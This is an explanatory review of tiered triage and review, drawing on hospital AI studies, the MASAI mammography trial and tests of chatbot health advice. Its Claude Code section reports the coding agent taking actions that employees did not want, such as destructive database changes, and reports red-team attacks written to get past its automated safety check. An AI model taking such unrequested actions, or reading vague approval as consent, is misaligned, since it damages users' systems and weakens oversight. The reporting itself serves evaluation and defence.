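An average time saving can hide the longer wait of patients whom the software misses. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, modelled a single radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and takes 10 minutes per scan. One scan in ten shows the urgent condition. The software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 11% of the others, which is typical of devices on the American market. Without the software, everyone would wait 40 minutes; with it, the average patient with the condition is seen about 36 minutes sooner. On the same assumptions, a flagged patient waits under 2 minutes and a missed one about 49. In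 the model, the radiologist drops the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. The software's benefit would be somewhat smaller if radiologists finished what they were reading.

In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) tracked the longest waits as well as the averages. They simulated 11,000 days at a Hamburg university hospital, using the hospital's own arrival and reporting times. The AI ranked each X-ray by the most urgent of eight findings it could detect. The average time to a report fell from 80 minutes to 36 for a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and rose from 80 to 114 for normal X-rays. But the AI missed 18% of pneumothoraces, and the longest time to a report for a pneumothorax rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, almost 20 hours. The longest time was 320 minutes when they simulated a perfect classifier.

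Making the AI more sensitive did not fix this. When it was set to miss only 5% of pneumothoraces, the longest time was 1,293 minutes, probably because the few it missed waited behind many more false alarms.

Most missed patients in the simulation probably waited much less time than the one who waited longest. If flagged pneumothoraces waited at least as long as they would have with a perfect classifier, the averages imply that missed ones waited about an hour at most on average, which is less than with no AI. Many of those X-rays also showed another finding, such as fluid around the lung, that would have moved them up the list. An X-ray with only one subtle sign would not have moved up if the AI missed that sign.

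AI triage can also delay patients with an urgent condition it wasn't built to detect. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) modelled a queue of brain scans checked by two AI tools, one for blocked arteries and one for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer covering. Neither tool looked for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed closer to the brain, which the researchers assumed to be more urgent than the subdural kind. Patients with the two targeted conditions were seen sooner, so a test limited to those conditions would have shown only benefits. But if the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes 30 minutes per scan, the model's assumptions imply that patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage wait 20 to 25 minutes longer than with no AI. Some of them escaped the delay only because the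 subdural tool flagged their scans by mistake. When the researchers made that tool flag more scans wrongly, these patients on average waited less than with no AI.

Doctors also put serious cases in slow queues. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, an October 2026 evaluation in Wales, covered 848 stomach biopsies, 40 of which showed cancer. Six of the 40 were in the routine pathway, where the median time to a report reached 26 working days at one site. In a simulation, AI flagged all 40 and would have moved the six to the front on the first day, but it also raised 23 false cancer alerts. With only 40 cancers, the true miss rate could still be around 7%, and no patient got an earlier result. But the AI should be compared with the existing labels, which had put 15% of the cancers in the slow queue.

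The results of one hospital study seem at first to violate the conservation law. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival without AI and then, after a four-week break, from an AI-ordered list with AI help in writing the reports. Average turnaround fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 for normal ones.

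Reordering alone could not have helped every tier. The radiologists' median time to write a report also fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and the study cannot separate the effect of faster work from that of reordering. It measured turnaround from the start of a reporting session, so its figures are not patients' waiting times. Even so, faster reviews are a plausible explanation for the gain in the low tier. In the worked example, making each review 10% shorter cuts the low-priority wait from 113 minutes to 47, which is less than the wait with no tiers and the original review times. Using AI to shorten reviews can help the low tier more than any change in the order would, provided that the organisation does not use the time saved to cut staff and that the shorter reviews catch as many errors.

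### Caps on waiting

A cap on waiting time moves a case to the front of the list after a set time, whatever its label. Baltruschat and colleagues added one to their simulation. The longest time for a pneumothorax fell from 1,178 minutes to 979, which was still longer than with no AI. The average rose by only 3 minutes. For congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, the longest time fell from 2,018 minutes to 1,357. Average times for several less urgent findings fell slightly, so the cap had little downside in that hospital.

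A cap works well when few cases reach it. If many do, minor cases fill the front of the list and the order becomes closer to first come, first served. With the reviewer in the example busy 90% of the time, the conservation law means the average wait over all cases is 90 minutes in any order, so the association could not see everyone within an hour by rearranging the list. It would need more reviewers, shorter reviews or fewer cases.

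### Priorities that rise with time waited

A gentler rule lets every case gain priority as it waits, with urgent cases gaining faster. Kleinrock analysed this rule as well. If b is the rate at which minor cases gain priority divided by the rate for urgent ones, the average low-priority wait is

W₂ = W / (1 − ρ₁(1 − b))

where W is the first-come, first-served wait. The conservation law then gives the high-priority wait. Setting b to 1 gives first come, first served, and setting it to 0 gives strict priority. The table shows average waits in minutes for the worked example.

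| Order of review | High, 90% busy | Low, 90% busy | High, 95% busy | Low, 95% busy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 90 | 90 | 190 | 190 |
| Strict priority | 11 | 113 | 12 | 238 |
| Urgent cases gain priority 10 times as fast | 21 | 110 | 34 | 232 |
| Urgent cases gain priority twice as fast | 55 | 100 | 111 | 211 |

When the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, each minute this rule takes off the average low-priority wait adds three and a half minutes to the average high-priority wait. The rule also helps mislabelled urgent cases only slightly. Under the rule in the last row, they wait an average of 100 minutes instead of 113, while correctly labelled ones wait 55 instead of 11. If a tenth of urgent cases are mislabelled, the average wait for all urgent cases is about 60 minutes, compared with 21 under strict priority.

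The better argument for rising priorities is that they prevent extremely long waits. Under strict priority, any number of later arrivals can overtake a minor case. Under the rule in the last row, an urgent case can overtake a minor one only if the urgent case has waited more than half as long, so a tenant with a damp patch eventually reaches the front. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a simulation by Annarumma and colleagues that ranked images by both predicted urgency and time already waited. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* reports that the average delay for critical images fell from 11.2 days to 2.7. The AI also ranked one X-ray as normal although it showed an abnormality hidden behind the heart, and credit for waiting can move such misranked cases up the queue.

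Letting cases gain priority as they wait protects urgent cases least when the system is busiest. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, proved that as a system approaches full capacity, waits under this rule grow without limit in every tier, whereas under strict priority they do so only in the lowest. They also simulated a surge of minor cases that raised the load on a three-tier system from 70% to 99.9% of capacity. All three queues grew long until the simulation switched to strict priority, which shortened the top two. Oz and colleagues suggest that when a system is close to capacity, the upper tiers should keep gaining priority with time while the lowest gains almost none by comparison. This would protect correctly labelled urgent cases, but any urgent case mistakenly placed in the lowest tier would wait even longer.

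Another compromise is to give low-priority cases no credit for waiting until a fixed time has passed. Bilodeau and Stanford (2020), in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue*, showed that this produces waits between those under strict priority and ordinary rising priorities. They found that starting the credit immediately was always best for certain common hospital targets, such as seeing a set share of patients within a set time.

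All of these rules give a case higher priority the longer it waits. That makes sense when the harm grows over time, as with a leak, but less sense when most of the harm comes early. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of content-moderation queues, tested a formula that ranks posts by how many views they are likely to gather, with extra weight for posts likely to be about civic issues, health or COVID-19. It ranks by expected views because a harmful post that spreads fast can reach a large audience before anyone removes it. Once most of a post's audience has seen it, moving it up the queue because of its long wait would prevent little harm and would delay the review of posts that are still spreading.

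## Controlled comparisons of tiered and uniform review

Controlled comparisons measure the errors that get through each kind of review, while worked examples and queueing models rely on assumed error rates. Two of the most informative comparisons come from breast screening in Sweden and from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### The MASAI trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which scans needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10.

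Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that only 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10. That group therefore needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Radiologists still found more cancers in the AI group (338 compared with 262), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 compared with 765).

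Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some are tumours the radiologists missed, and others grew after the scan. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

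Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (93 women). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly be from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more because AI would save work. The result met that standard, known as non-inferiority, but did not establish that using AI reduces interval cancers.

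Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but it came much more from the 76 extra cancers found at screening than from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. The types of cancer are more reassuring. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the subtypes with a poorer prognosis (43 compared with 59). Screening in the AI group also found no more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless.

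### Where the cancers were

An earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, covered the first 80,000 women, about half of them in the AI group. They grouped the cancers found at screening by AI score.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
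| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The low tier, with scores of 1 to 9, contained 92% of the women and 15% of the cancers found. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer took about 100 hours of reading among scans scored 1 to 7, and about 33 minutes among scans scored 10, even with two readers. On those figures, a programme that spends each extra hour where it prevents the most harm would not start by adding a second reader for the lowest scores.

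Interval cancers follow a different pattern. The trial's headline results report them by group, not by AI score, but *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, found that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. If the same was true in MASAI, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group were in the low tier, which is more than half of the residual harm, at least by number of cancers. Each woman in the low tier would have had about a tenth of the risk of a woman in the top tier, roughly 0.9 interval cancers per 1,000 compared with 10.

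A second radiologist could not have prevented most of those 45 interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. That range suggests that a reader had a good chance of spotting 9 to 14 of the cancers in the low tier, which included about 49,000 women. The number may be lower because the AI had rated those scans as less suspicious.

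### What the trial can say about tiers

The AI group differed from the control group in more than the number of readers. Radiologists could see each scan's score. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists switched on the marks after their own first look. The researchers told radiologists to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Any of these changes could have raised detection enough to hide a loss from removing the second reader.

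To separate the effects, the trial would have needed a third group in which two radiologists read every scan with AI support. Hernström and colleagues describe an earlier Spanish study that tested a similar arrangement. Detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and they considered this similar to the rise in MASAI for women of the same age. This suggests that AI support produced most of the gain and that dropping the second reader had little effect on detection. But the Spanish study compared its patients with matched patients from the past, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

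MASAI also did not compare two ways of allocating the same number of readings, because the AI group had far fewer. Only about 4,000 of that group's readings were second readings, and most of the rest were first readings that every woman got. The trial therefore comes close to comparing one radiologist with AI against two without it. A uniform scheme with nearly the same workload would give every woman one radiologist with AI support. The trial's results cannot be used to estimate how much the second reader for the top 7% adds to that.

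The overall result could also conceal a loss in the low tier. Suppose AI support prevented 20 interval cancers among women with a score of 10, while the loss of a second reader caused 9 among the others. The total would still fall from 93 to 82, as it did in the trial. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that Lång's team is running the same software on the control group's scans to compare how radiologists perform at low and high scores. This work could rule out such a loss. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, low-scoring women in the control group are a fair comparison for low-scoring women in the AI group.

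In that work, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group than in the control group (31 against 40), although they found more cancers overall. These tumours can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that a retrospective study did not find that lobular cancers tend to get low AI scores. If the pattern held up, though, women with this kind of tumour would be worse off while others benefited.

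The trial used one AI system, one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), says the trial collected no data on race or ethnicity, so its results cannot show whether the AI sorts some groups of women less accurately than others.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

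In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's scan. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a prospective study of 31,301 women in which a Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot compared standard double reading with a scheme that left some scans to AI alone. Scans that the same AI system rated as low risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The scheme cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the share of women recalled for further tests from 4.8% to 5.5%.

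The total rose even though nobody read roughly two-thirds of the scans, so the scheme more than made up for any cancers lost among them. But a detection rate counts only the cancers that a programme finds. Measuring the harm among the unread scans requires follow-up like MASAI's for interval cancers. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the Spanish researchers call for extra safeguards before anyone adopts the scheme, including automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance.

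*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* gives some idea of the likely loss, using past scans from 99,489 women in Norway's screening programme. If nobody had read the scans with AI scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have had 71% less to read, and the programme would have missed 21 of the 688 cancers they found, or 3.1%. The matching figure in MASAI was 6 of 244, or 2.5%.

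The low tier can thus contain over half of the interval cancers while its last human check finds few cancers. Radiologists by definition did not catch the interval cancers, so leaving those scans unread would not have made the outcome worse. Removing the check would mean missing the much smaller number of low-scoring cancers that radiologists do catch.

Six cancers among 30,464 women is a low rate, but each cancer still matters to the woman who has it. A radiologist can also act on information outside the image. In Lång and colleagues' analysis, about a quarter of the recalls in the low tier (114 of 440) followed symptoms women had reported, such as a lump, compared with 11 of 416 in the top tier. Software that analyses only the image would not have that information, so a programme without human reading would need another way for those women to reach a doctor.

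Better software may not help the women whose cancers radiologists already miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of the AI gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

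Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Its automatic mode replaces most of those prompts with three tiers. The lowest tier lets through, unchecked, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions the user has already chosen to allow. In the second tier, Anthropic also lets edits to files within the user's project go ahead, because the user can inspect them later in the project's version history. Everything else, including most commands and any change outside the project, goes to an automated check that can block it.

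This check is itself tiered. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flags. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic introduced the automatic mode because of approval fatigue. The 97% approval rate does not settle whether users were paying attention, but other figures from Anthropic make inattention more likely. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the higher rate shows that they will read and refuse something when they think it is worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips permission checks, so the alternative to tiered review was often no review.

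### The study with paid testers

To compare people with the automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 13.6% (143 of 1,053) of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89% (937) of the same commands.

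The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. Those figures imply that 110 commands got past both. Adding these testers as a second review after the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point, but it would also have restored all the prompts.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence here that reviewing everything can tire a reviewer, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, perhaps by working faster and reading less. Even early on, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers.

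The testers were paid to finish sessions in a test environment rather than working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a prompt than someone who could lose a week's work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that an automated check can beat inattentive approval, but it does not show how the check compares with an engineer who is protecting a live system.

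Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Unlike the participants in the tester study, these users were doing their own work. However, they had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode, so they are not rates of harm across all sessions.

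### What the automated check lets through

The automated check did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, or approval of a similar action, as the user's consent.

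The rate also reflects a choice about how often to interrupt people. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. Adding the slower stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. A company that minded interruptions less could have chosen a different balance.

Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action. So people working on their own code do sometimes catch the actions that matter, but a set selected this way can't show how often. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the automatic mode is "arguably a regression". Its August 2026 announcement still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

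Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these studies and had reasons to want favourable results. It reports that among business customers who adopted the automatic mode, users submitted about 25% more code changes. The outside tests included one by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which wrote attacks designed to defeat the check. The check missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in automatic mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so an independent trial with engineers working on their own projects would now be very useful.

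The tester study also provides little evidence about the lower tiers. It used dangerous commands of the kind that reach the automated check, and it did not measure the harm from project edits that nobody looks at until later, if ever. An edit that introduces a security flaw might do more damage than many commands, and version history helps only if someone notices the flaw.

### Equal review as a baseline

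Giving every case the same review, which critics of tiering often have in mind as the alternative, performed badly in the tester study because people approved nearly everything. Hospitals have had a similar problem with software that warns of dangerous drug combinations. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted warnings by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital that did not. The hospitals may differ in other ways, and the 100% rate suggests that the first hospital's software may not have let clinicians override severe warnings, but the gap is still very large.

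Double reading in MASAI was a much better baseline. Its specialist radiologists caught nearly three-quarters of the cancers, and nothing in the trial suggests they were exhausted, so the result does not depend on a weak baseline as Anthropic's does. Tiering still performed no worse, with little more than half the readings. Lång and colleagues warn, however, that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI as they get used to it. A radiologist who has read thousands of low-scoring scans without finding a cancer may start to approve them much as the testers approved prompts.

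Both arrangements that did well kept some protection for cases they rated as minor. A radiologist read every low-scoring scan, and Claude Code's unchecked edits stayed within a project whose history the user could inspect. These results support lighter review of minor cases much more strongly than they support no review. The Spanish study is the main evidence for removing human review entirely, and even there the AI examined every scan.

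Limited attention is also a weaker reason to leave a tier unchecked when the reviewer is automated. Anthropic's check was as effective late in a session as at the start, and the company exempts routine edits mainly to avoid delay. An organisation with a fast, reasonably accurate automated check could run it on every case and use its tiers only to decide which cases a person should see.

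## Structured tests of how well stakes are estimated

Researchers can test how well a system estimates stakes by giving it cases whose correct priority they have already decided. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because the researchers know the right answer even for cases the system rates as minor. But they choose which cases to include, so the error rate in a test can be far from the rate among the cases an organisation receives.

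### How estimates go wrong

Some errors are random. The housing association's software might rate a damp bedroom as minor on Monday and moderate on Tuesday, even though the damp hasn't changed. Running it several times and averaging the ratings would reduce these errors.

Averaging does not correct for a poor proxy, because the proxy produces the same error every time. If the association judges how badly tenants need a repair by how often they have phoned about it, tenants who work nights or dislike phone calls will always seem able to wait.

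An estimate can also accurately measure the stakes for the wrong party. A leak in a stairwell may cost the association more than mould in a child's bedroom, so software that learns from repair bills will put the stairwell first. Homelessness services have a related conflict. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, note that policies often require caseworkers to help the most vulnerable households first, while the outcomes used to evaluate those workers favour households that would benefit most.

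A correct label can go out of date. A damp patch that was minor when the tenant reported it may be bringing down the ceiling a week later, but it stays in the low tier unless someone rates it again. Reports can also leave out important facts. If a tenant writes "bit of damp, no rush" and doesn't mention the child's asthma, the software can't take it into account.

### Health spending as a measure of need

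A well-known proxy failure involved software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th, their doctors were asked to consider enrolling them. Everyone else was effectively in a low tier.

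The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

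The software was good at predicting cost, the task its developers had set. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The remedy was to predict a different target, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such errors earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible targets, which its developers tried on the cost example with data from only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same programme to examine how the choice of risk factors affects who is selected.

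This is strong evidence that the software consistently gave one group too low a priority, but weaker evidence of how much harm followed, because health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. A tax agency makes a similar choice when it decides what its audit software should predict.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. One of its stated purposes was to recommend how urgently people should see a clinician. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases, as they report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The cases were two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests.

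The researchers presented each vignette in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether they passed on a misleading comment such as a friend's reassurance. This produced 960 responses. The four possible recommendations were to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the correct answers, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency.

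In vignettes with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 52% of responses to emergencies (33 of 64), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It overestimated the urgency in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases (83 of 128), mostly by one level, and sent none of those patients to the emergency department. It did much better at the two levels in between, with 93% correct for cases that could wait weeks and 77% for those that needed a doctor within two days. An organisation that sorted its cases this way would put some of its most serious cases and many minor ones in the middle tiers.

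The 52% comes from only two illnesses. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling all six conditions gives an undertriage rate of 17%, but that figure depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers picked. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer also objected that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if changing the patient's details rarely changes the answer.

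Both illnesses that ChatGPT Health undertriaged can get worse quickly. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB that the problem arose in cases with an "element of time" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The software seems to have rated how ill the patient was at that moment, which is a poor guide when the label has to hold for the next two days.

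### What changed the advice

A misleading comment had an effect only in the borderline vignettes, where it raised the share of responses that differed from the usual advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. The study's abstract reports a large effect, an odds ratio of 11.7, and links it to friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. However, some of the comments were false alarms, and the odds ratio counts changes in either direction. Of the 40 changes, including eight with no comment, 21 were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the changes that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

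In the clearer cases, undertriage was slightly less common with a misleading comment than without one (15 of 112 responses compared with 20, according to the study's supplement), but the difference could easily be chance. Other people's remarks can move a borderline rating, but the study is weak evidence that they cause missed emergencies.

Race and sex had no significant effect. In the clearer urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health undertriaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and White patients in 14.3%. But the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher, so they can't rule out a serious bias.

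Overtriage of non-urgent vignettes fell from 95% when the software had only symptoms and history to 34% when it also had test results and other findings. For ketoacidosis, the extra data made triage worse. The software undertriaged the case in none of the 16 responses based on symptoms alone but in five of the 16 with test results, sometimes citing the normal ones as reassuring. Similarly, for a patient who described suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although blood tests reveal little about suicide risk. In a wider set of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four.

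### Criticism and retests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which is designed for conversations with follow-up questions. The company also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving the model. The objection about typical use has some merit, because the researchers instructed the software to choose a level even if it would normally have asked for more information.

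*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered by giving the same 60 vignettes, in four formats, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The emergency column covers the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged | All answers in accepted range |
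| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% | 82% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% | 79% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% | 84% |

With the original prompt, the six models sent every ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department, and all their errors were on the asthma vignette without test results. The 50% in free text makes the answers look much worse than they were. They typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test result was bad or symptoms got worse. Two AI judges had to fit that advice into one of the four levels, and they often chose "24 to 48 hours". The safety of the advice depends on whether the patient does the home test and acts on the result, which no single-message evaluation can measure.

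The physician who checked the retest also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues had written that no experienced clinician would delay such a case. If the retest's physician is right, 28 of the original 33 errors were not errors, leaving five missed cases of ketoacidosis in 32 responses. That failure would still be serious, but much smaller than the headline result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they cannot show whether the service has improved.

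Error rates in other recent tests vary widely with the cases and the model. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8% of high-risk breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports undertriage of 10% to 22% across three chatbots. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* found that nearly all of 22 ChatGPT models caught every emergency, but the test included only two emergencies. The best model recognised 48% of the cases that people could have treated at home.

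Overall accuracy can hide these differences. Six models averaged 89% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, where half the vignettes were emergencies. A system that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% without distinguishing emergencies from other cases.

### Where to put the cut-off

A system can judge the chance of an emergency well and still give bad advice if it needs too much certainty before acting. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two by asking models for a probability in one query and for advice in another, using Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes. Suppose that missing an emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, and that p is the probability of an emergency. Sending the patient to hospital is then the better choice when pR is greater than 1 − p, or

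p > 1 / (1 + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the cut-off falls to 9%.

When an emergency and a non-emergency were paired at random, the models rated the real emergency as the likelier emergency in 95% to 99% of pairs. ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of non-emergency patients to hospital. Without being told how serious each kind of mistake was, other models, including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies but had false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. These figures depend on the same two illnesses and the same disputed asthma label.

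Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. It caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no more false alarms. Lowering a cut-off normally produces more false alarms, so a badly placed cut-off can't fully explain the missed emergencies. Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied one consistent standard, but they could not check because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available.

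If an organisation's software ranks cases well but sets the cutoff in the wrong place, the organisation can move the cutoff. If the ranking is poor, moving the cutoff only trades missed cases for false alarms. Even a good ranking can produce many false alarms when serious cases are rare. In Yamin and colleagues' main analysis, one vignette in nine was an emergency, but in the low tier of the earlier worked example, only one case in 200 was serious. A 12% false-alarm rate in that tier would mean about 24 false alarms for every serious case. The real rate might be lower, since a dripping tap is probably easier to dismiss than a case that doctors wrote as a test.

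Telling a model how serious each kind of mistake is doesn't always change its decisions as intended. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 followed such instructions closely, Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, and some smaller models without step-by-step reasoning hardly adjusted. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but still acted as though errors hardly mattered, even when the penalties were severe. An organisation that gives its software such instructions therefore still has to check which cases the software puts in each tier.

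### What people leave out

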